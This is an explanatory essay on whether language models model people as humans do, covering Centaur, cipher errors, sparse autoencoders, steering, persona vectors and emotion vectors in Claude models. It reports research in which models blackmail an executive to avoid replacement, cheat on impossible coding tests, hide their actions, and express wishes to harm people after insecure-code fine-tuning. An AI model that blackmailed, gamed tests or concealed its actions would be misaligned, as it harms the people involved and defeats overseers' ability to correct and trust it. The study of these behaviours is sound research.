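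Predicting a person's next choice is easier when the model can see all of that person's earlier choices. The researchers therefore also had Centaur play some games alone, with its own earlier choices as input. In the spaceship task, some people repeat whatever choice got them treasure last time, while others work out which ship usually leads to the planet with the treasure. Centaur's runs included both strategies and mixtures of them, in proportions similar to people's. This is still a test of output, but it is demanding because a strategy produces a pattern across many choices.

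Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They report that the extra training also brought Centaur's internal activity closer to recordings from human brains, which is evidence that its representations are human-like. Much of the criticism is about whether any of this shows a human-like process.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur did best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always press J, or deleted everything except the keys the participant had pressed. Centaur predicted people less well with the altered transcripts than with the originals. But it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two of the four when given only the keys.

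Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, but the test with the false order doesn't show that. Centaur is meant to predict a participant, and the rest of the transcript shows a participant who keeps pressing other keys. A good predictor would infer that this person was ignoring the order.

The test with only the key presses is more damaging. Someone who has pressed J in eight of the last ten rounds will probably press it again, and a model can predict that without a theory of the mind. Where predictions from such habits are enough to beat the specialised models, beating them is weak evidence that Centaur thinks about the task as people do.

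*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) objects more generally that Centaur does the same thing whether a participant is picking slot machines or remembering letters. In both experiments, it continues a story about a participant. The paper accepts that Centaur may become very good at this. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur provides no mechanisms for how people think.

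The first objection applies to every language model, and it doesn't settle the matter. A network could continue the slot machine story by carrying out something like the participant's reasoning. Evidence either way would have to come from inside the network or from cases where it behaves differently from people.

According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. The difference in memory is to be expected, because Centaur has access to the whole transcript whenever it makes a prediction, while a participant asked to recall digits has to remember them.

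*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found a similar mismatch in ordinary language models. The models learned about options by trying them, and overall they chose much as people do. But their choices after particular outcomes showed a strong bias towards the most recent results, and people didn't share that bias. Two players can each pick the risky option 40% of the time, one because he remembers a bad loss and the other because he copies whatever won last. The order of their choices would show that they decide differently.

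### Errors that depend on the answer

Another way to look for a difference in process is to give a model a task with a fixed method and see what makes it fail. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Embers of autoregression* with 11 tasks, including simple ciphers. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "Stay here" into "Fgnl urer". Moving each letter back 13 places decodes the message, whether or not the message makes sense.

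GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also tended to turn unlikely sentences into likely ones. For example, when the correct answer was that some names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted".

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. A network looking for the best output in effect multiplies two numbers:

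P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

For a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so the second shouldn't matter. But a network's estimates are never that exact. Suppose it estimates from the letters that "chanted" is 9 times as likely as "changed", but "changed" is 100 times as likely in such a sentence. The combined odds are 100 to 9 for "changed", so the network writes that.

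People do something like this when they overlook a misprint. The results for different shifts are harder to match to human behaviour. Forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and shifts of 1 and 3 are common in explanations of ciphers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with these three shifts, and fewer than 3% with any other. McCoy and colleagues argue that a person who could decode one message would know the method and could use it for any shift. They did not test this on people, and someone who had memorised the table for 13 without understanding it might do as badly with 12. But few people who understand the cipher would fail almost completely when the shift changes.

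*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used shift ciphers to separate difficulty from familiarity. The size of the shift affects how many steps decoding takes, and its popularity affects how often a model has seen it. The paper found signs of real reasoning as well as memorisation when models worked step by step.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. It did far better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more tokens to reach unlikely answers. When the researchers made the tasks harder, it again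 did worse on some rare versions than on common ones.

In 2024, models still favoured likely text after a good deal of training in reasoning. They have since become far better at exact work, and the pattern may have faded or moved to harder problems. It comes from how the models reached their answers rather than from what they had learned about people, so it is only indirect evidence of how they predict people. Nobody in these tests asked GPT-4 or o1 to decode a message as a person would, mistakes included.

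## Tests of whether models of people also drive the model's own behaviour, from 2025

A friend who predicts Alice's anger by empathising with her uses the same machinery that makes the friend angry. A language model would resemble the friend in this respect if the internal features that represent anger in characters and users also made the assistant write angrily. If the assistant's hostility came from separate features, the model would be more like the sober actress.

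Shared parts would not show that anger works in the network as it does in a person.

### Finding a feature and testing what it does

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents a concept. One way to find it is to average the activations over many texts that involve the concept and subtract the average over other texts. If activations consisted of only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) on angry stories and (1, 1) on stories in general, the difference would be (2, 0), so a large first number would indicate anger.

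A sparse autoencoder finds features without labelled texts. It is a second, smaller network that learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation h as a sum of just a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with almost every f equal to 0

Researchers read the texts on which a feature's value, f, is largest and name the feature after what those texts have in common, such as sarcasm.

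Both methods find only correlations. To test whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers add it to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering:

h′ = h + α · m · v

Here v is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, m is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α is the strength. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is a twentieth as long as a typical activation. If adding the direction makes the text hostile and subtracting it makes the text calmer, the direction affects what the model writes, but the direction might still represent something other than anger, such as swearing.

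### The assistant as one of the characters

Marks and colleagues call their account of assistants the persona selection model. On this account, post-training supplies evidence about which of the network's many personas the assistant is. If training rewards the reply y to the message x, then roughly

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

This formula is the rule for inferring a writer from a text, applied to training examples. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong as a full description of post-training, because networks also learn some new things then.

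Their account predicts that an assistant uses the features its network learned for representing other people, and many examples fit. In 2024, researchers found features for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), secrecy and sarcasm that were strongly active on pretraining text in which people showed those traits. Adding the features to a Claude model's activations made the assistant show the same traits. Another feature was active both when the assistant faced an ethical dilemma and on stories about characters facing one.

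Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually also work on its post-trained version, so most features seem to survive post-training. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be one-sided. If features from pretraining are easier to interpret than those added in post-training, researchers will find more of the pretraining features even if the new ones matter just as much.

### From insecure code to general hostility

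In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security holes. The models then behaved badly on unrelated questions, and some gave answers that expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the conversations presented the insecure code as educational.

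The persona selection model explains this in terms of the sort of person who would slip a security hole into code that a customer had asked for. Such a person might be malicious, a saboteur or just sarcastic, so training on such code makes all those personas more likely. The same reasoning explains why a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the nineteenth century.

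One commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the theory would also have seemed right if the models had stayed polite. One of the three researchers replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes, because the answers in them add security holes for no apparent reason.

This disagreement depends on how much more likely a malicious programmer is than a careless one to write each insecure reply. Suppose one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, the rest are careless, and a malicious one is twice as likely to write each reply. After 10 replies by the same programmer, the odds of malice are about even, and after 20 they are about 1,000 to 1. But if a careless programmer is just as likely to write each reply, the odds never change. The theory therefore predicts emergent misalignment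 only if the examples look deliberate. The educational version supports this explanation, since a request for insecure code gives the programmer an innocent reason to write it. Developers now use the same method, called inoculation prompting, to stop bad behaviour in training from spreading.

The most direct evidence comes from GPT-4o's internals. Marks and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in misaligned versions of the model. Steering with this feature strengthened or suppressed the bad behaviour. In pretraining documents, the feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so a feature GPT-4o used to represent such characters also drove the assistant's own hostility.

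### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

Other researchers have found directions for whole character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that needs only a description of the trait in words. The difference between the average activations with and without the trait is a persona vector. Subtracting this vector can suppress a trait that a model picked up in training.

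In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Instructions, examples in a prompt and further training could each raise or lower a trait, all through that trait's vector. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training selects a persona much as a prompt does. The vector for evil could also be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, each active on pretraining text about its subject.

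*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found a single direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character. According to Marks and colleagues, the assistant sits at one extreme, close to helpful, professional human characters. Pushing the model the other way seems to make it stop identifying as an AI. The direction also exists in the base models, which have had no training as assistants, where it appears to represent people who resemble an assistant.

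The model's position on this axis is somewhat unstable. Users can shift it deliberately with certain prompts, and emotional conversations can shift it without anyone intending to. These shifts are easier to explain if the network still holds many characters besides the one it was trained to play.

### 171 emotions in one model

The most detailed test so far is by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each set of stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed directions that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text.

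The resulting vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. The "angry" vector became active when a user wrote that a colleague had taken credit for their work. Another user wrote that they felt great after taking a painkiller and wanted more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the user was equally cheerful.

The vectors also had a human-like arrangement. They differed mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions were, and their positions on this scale correlated with people's ratings at 0.81. For a second scale, from subdued to intense, the correlation was 0.66. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) found similar scales in another model. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the arrangement surprising, because simple statistics about emotion words might also produce it.

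To test whether the model has separate emotion features for the assistant, the researchers used dialogues in which the human and the assistant felt different emotions. The vectors for the assistant's emotion during its own turns were very similar to those for the human's emotion during the human's turns. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. The model therefore seems to use one set of vectors for whoever is speaking, though the researchers may have missed features specific to the assistant.

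A second set of vectors represented the emotions of the other party in a conversation, in directions nearly unrelated to those of the first set. This may be how a model can represent a tenant's anger and still draft a calm reply. In eight conversations where one would expect the assistant to feel differently from the user, the emotions represented just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with those in the reply itself, but only 0.11 with those at the end of the user's message.

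### What the emotion vectors do

The researchers then steered the model in situations that gave it a reason to misbehave. In one, the model plays an AI called Alex, which learns from company emails that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. This experiment used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too often recognised that it was being tested. In another, the model had to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The tests used only evenly spaced numbers, so the model could cheat with a formula that works only for such lists.

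| Steering at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it.

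A weak push towards "angry" increased blackmail, but a strong one reduced it, because the enraged assistant told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten the executive with. An enraged person might make the same mistake, and a general increase in the model's harmfulness would not explain it. But stories are full of people who ruin their own plans when they are angry, so a theory of how anger looks from the outside could also produce this pattern.

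The vectors also affected which activities the model preferred. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into chess-style ratings. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough that an activity chosen 50% of the time would be chosen about 77% of the time. Steering with the "hostile" vector lowered the rating by 303 points, which would reduce the 50% to about 15%.

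Most of this structure seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers applied the same vectors to the base model, its activations just before a reply correlated with those of the finished assistant at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. Post-training made the assistant gloomier, more reflective, less playful and less spiteful.

Sonnet 4.5 therefore passes the test of shared parts, because the same vectors represent a character's desperation and make the assistant act desperately. But a person who is furious with a colleague stays tense while ordering lunch, whereas the emotion vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's lasting mood. It did fairly well on dialogues like those it was trained on, but the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little to do with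 emotion.

The model can look back at earlier tokens, so it may work out a speaker's mood again whenever it needs to, which would be at least one difference from how a person does it. In *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment on the paper, the neuroscience laboratory Luo Lab calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us anything about those in brains.

### Emotions or situations?

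Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether the vectors represent emotions. Stories about desperate people are also stories about people who are running out of options. A network might represent that situation instead, and the "desperate" vector would then pick up the part of that representation that goes with emotional language. Steering with the vector would still change the model's behaviour, but by making the model represent the situation as hopeless.

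Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one group of tests, vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, while vectors for unpleasant ones made the model stop and think. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait rather than an emotion, also made it stop and think. In other tests, the activity of the "desperate" vector rose as the model failed at a task and fell once it found a way to cheat. Peiris thinks both sets of results occur because the model does what usually comes next in the situation it represents.

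Some of Peiris's other evidence is weaker. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate", it cheated without sounding desperate. Peiris takes this as a sign that desperation wasn't the cause, but people can also act out of desperation while keeping their composure. Peiris also finds it odd that vectors for hope and satisfaction rose when Mythos Preview presented a wrong proof, but a student who hands in a wrong proof may feel satisfied too.

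The proposed tests are more useful. Anthropic studied episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. It reported that features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion were active, but did not report the activity of the emotion vectors. If those vectors stayed flat during the episodes, anyone who monitored only emotions would miss the concealment. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* deals with part of the problem differently, by keeping emotional words out of the input texts and prompting the model to express different emotions, so that differences in the activations couldn't come from the texts themselves.

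Which side is right matters less for the question of empathy, because even if the vector represents having no way out, the model still uses one representation for a character's predicament and its own. But two people with no way out may feel quite differently, since feelings also depend on what people want. A model that represented only situations would therefore resemble a person less than one that also represented feelings.

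### A mask or an engine

Even if the assistant is a human-like character, something else in the network might control it. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is an alien agent wearing the assistant as a mask, and it could stop acting as the assistant in situations far from its training. At the other end, the network is an engine much like janus's simulator, and only the character has goals.

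If the engine view is right, an assistant should write like a base model when its input isn't set up as a conversation. It mostly does. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem as if it were part of a notebook file. Marks and colleagues count this behaviour against strong versions of the mask view, because they usually see no consistent goals in such text. The lack of visible goals is weaker evidence against an agent that would hide its goals until it had a reason to act on them.

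An experiment with a coin is harder to explain with the engine view. A user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they would give it a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result. Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, though the user was the one reporting the toss. Its base model usually gave both results about the same probability. The pattern held across 50 versions with different tasks.

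Pure prediction would not explain a preference for heads. On the mask view, the network itself has come to share the assistant's preferences. The engine view can also explain the result, if post-training has spread the assistant's traits to everything the network writes, including other people's words. The experiment therefore rules out only the simplest version of the engine view.

An intermediate view is that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system misleads its users even though neither character lies.

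This suggests testing the views by checking whether the features that represent bad behaviour in people are active when the model behaves badly. If the behaviour comes from a character, they should be. Features for lying should be active when Alice lies, but not when the model switches to Bob, and they might not be active for an alien agent either. The concealment features active in Mythos Preview fit the first case, provided they also respond to people who hide things.

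Some of the assistant's features do not come from humans. Marks and colleagues report that features representing chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, and computer-controlled characters in video games, are often active when Claude talks to users. When a Claude model was made to begin a thought about its secret goal, it went on to mention making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

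Post-training also creates features that the base model lacks, including some for refusing requests and for answering questions about the model's emotions. These made up less than 1% of all features in one study, but a single refusal feature can determine an entire reply.

### Good answers from disordered parts

All this evidence depends on the assumption that a network has fairly tidy representations for researchers to find. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Kumar and colleagues, argues that ordinary training tends instead to fragment information that belongs together and to make behaviours that should be independent interfere with one another. This is hard to notice because, as *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains, two networks can give the same answers on ordinary data but react differently when someone changes their internals.

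A fragmented network might represent a tenant's anger at a landlord and a woman's anger at her sister in unrelated ways. It could still write each person's letter well, but it might fail on a letter to a sister who is also the landlord. Learning to be patient in one case also might not make it more patient in the other.

Steering experiments change the network's internal state, which addresses part of this objection. But an average over 1,200 stories could hide the fragments. If anger at landlords and anger at sisters had different directions, the average would point somewhere between them, and adding it would increase both. Researchers could check this by building one vector from half the topics and another from the rest. The two would point the same way if the model had a single concept of anger, but not if it had fragments. Sofroniew and colleagues got similar vectors from stories and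 from dialogues, which is some evidence for a single concept.

In emergent misalignment, the toxic persona feature links writing insecure code with wanting to harm people. These are different things, but the link is more orderly than the interference that Kumar and colleagues describe, and people would recognise it. A mistake by Claude Haiku 4.5 is a better example of interference. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself.

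Marks and colleagues trace the mistake to a strong tendency to answer "no" to simple arithmetic questions. They suspect the network was trying to portray a character with contradictory traits. A simpler explanation is that two tendencies conflicted and nothing in the network reconciled them. An assistant can have shared, human-like features for emotions and still be inconsistent in other ways.

### From modelling people to caring about them

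A network could use the same features for itself and others without caring about anyone's welfare. Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (February 2023) that some concern for others should still arise by default in minds built like those of mammals. A brain receives only a few simple rewards, such as food and pain, but has to judge many new situations. So it learns a reward model, which uses the brain's internal description of a situation to predict how good or bad that situation will be. If the brain's descriptions of "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" are similar, the reward model will tend to predict something bad in both cases.

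Suppose the reward model adds up two numbers, one for pain in general and one for feeling it in one's own body. An animal that has only ever experienced its own pain, worth −10, cannot tell which number matters. A simple learning method would set both to −5. When the animal sees another in pain, only the first number applies, so the model predicts −5. The animal's actual rewards depend only on its own experience, but this prediction gives it a reason to prevent the other's pain. Millidge cites experiments in which rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so gave another rat an electric shock.

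Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the mistake would not last. Each time the animal watches another in pain and feels none itself, the prediction of −5 is wrong. Learning would soon move the predictions to 0 for another's pain and −10 for its own. He compares this to tofu and feta, which look alike, but nobody who dislikes tofu keeps disliking feta for that reason after tasting it. By the same logic, a person can easily tell eating tofu from watching a friend eat it.

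Byrnes accepts that the spillover may happen briefly in early childhood, and that thinking about another person's happiness uses some of the same neurons as being happy. He also believes that people simulate one another by default. But he denies that any of this is enough to make people care about one another. He thinks caring requires specific mechanisms, which evolution added.

Millidge answered in their discussion that the brain may supply a real reward or punishment when the prediction occurs, so that learning doesn't erase it. This would save the conclusion, but by adding an extra mechanism Millidge concedes much of Byrnes's point. Another commenter suggested that kindness might last because it usually benefits the person who is kind. Byrnes replied that people drop habits when circumstances change, and that someone who is kind only out of self-interest will stop when kindness no longer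 benefits them.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about brains. For the spillover to happen in a language model, its representation of the user's distress would have to resemble its representation of the assistant's own distress. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the two were nearly unrelated while the assistant was speaking. Millidge had expected a mind to avoid separate concepts for itself and others because they take up more storage. Sonnet 4.5 does store emotions twice, but it separates the current speaker from the other speaker, rather than itself from everyone else.

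Sonnet 4.5 has something that looks like care. In all eight conversations where the user's feelings differed from those expected of the assistant, the "loving" vector rose just before the reply. It was also highly active in both the base model and the finished assistant when a lonely user wrote that they no longer needed anyone else. This looks more like playing a kind character than taking on the user's feelings.

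A kind reply is not always good for the user. One user feared that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the assistant politely suggested that this was coincidence and offered a way to check. When steered strongly towards "loving", it told the user to stop fearing their gift and paint hopeful scenes.

### Whether more training would keep the character human

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 essay by Bostock, argues that developers will fail to preserve an assistant's human-like character, and any good conduct that comes from it, as AI becomes far more capable, even if the persona selection model is roughly right. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

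Bostock first describes how a character might affect a model that reasons at length. If a baby is in the way of a robot making coffee, a kind character might never suggest kicking the baby aside, or might suggest it and then reject the plan after predicting the result. Reinforcement learning changes both how a model comes up with plans and how it chooses between them. A superintelligent model would also face choices that no one in its training text had faced, so it would have to extend the character's values to new cases.

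People also extend their values, but not by solving programming and mathematics problems for rewards. Bostock says nobody fully understands how people do it. Because the processes differ, he expects them to lead to different values. He compares this to one person firing a paintball at a wall in the dark and another later shooting an arrow at the wall that will probably miss the paint.

The comparison overstates the case because the second shot isn't independent of the first. The character starts from a detailed model of people, so the comparison depends on how far later training moves the character away from that model. In Sonnet 4.5, post-training left the pattern of emotions fairly close to the base model's. A model trained with much more reinforcement learning might move further, and post-training already makes models somewhat worse at predicting people.

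Several readers raised other objections. One pointed out that humans who made themselves superintelligent would have no benevolent superintelligence to imitate either, so a fair comparison must specify a method of human enhancement, which would have its own risks. Another expected the traits strengthened by training to persist as the model grew, without changing suddenly at superintelligence. On this view, the danger is a character that was only pretending to be good and stops once it has power. A third thought developers need only build trustworthy AI researchers at about human level, which the training text does describe, and could leave the harder problem to them.

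Another reader noted that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the current character could already have given with some luck. Turning an answer it would give once in 64 tries into its usual one takes 6 bits of selection (log₂ 64), and for an answer it would give once in a million tries, it takes about 20. A small amount of training therefore can't turn a kind character into one that routinely does what it would almost never have done. But selection adds up over many rounds, so this protection weakens as developers do more reinforcement learning.
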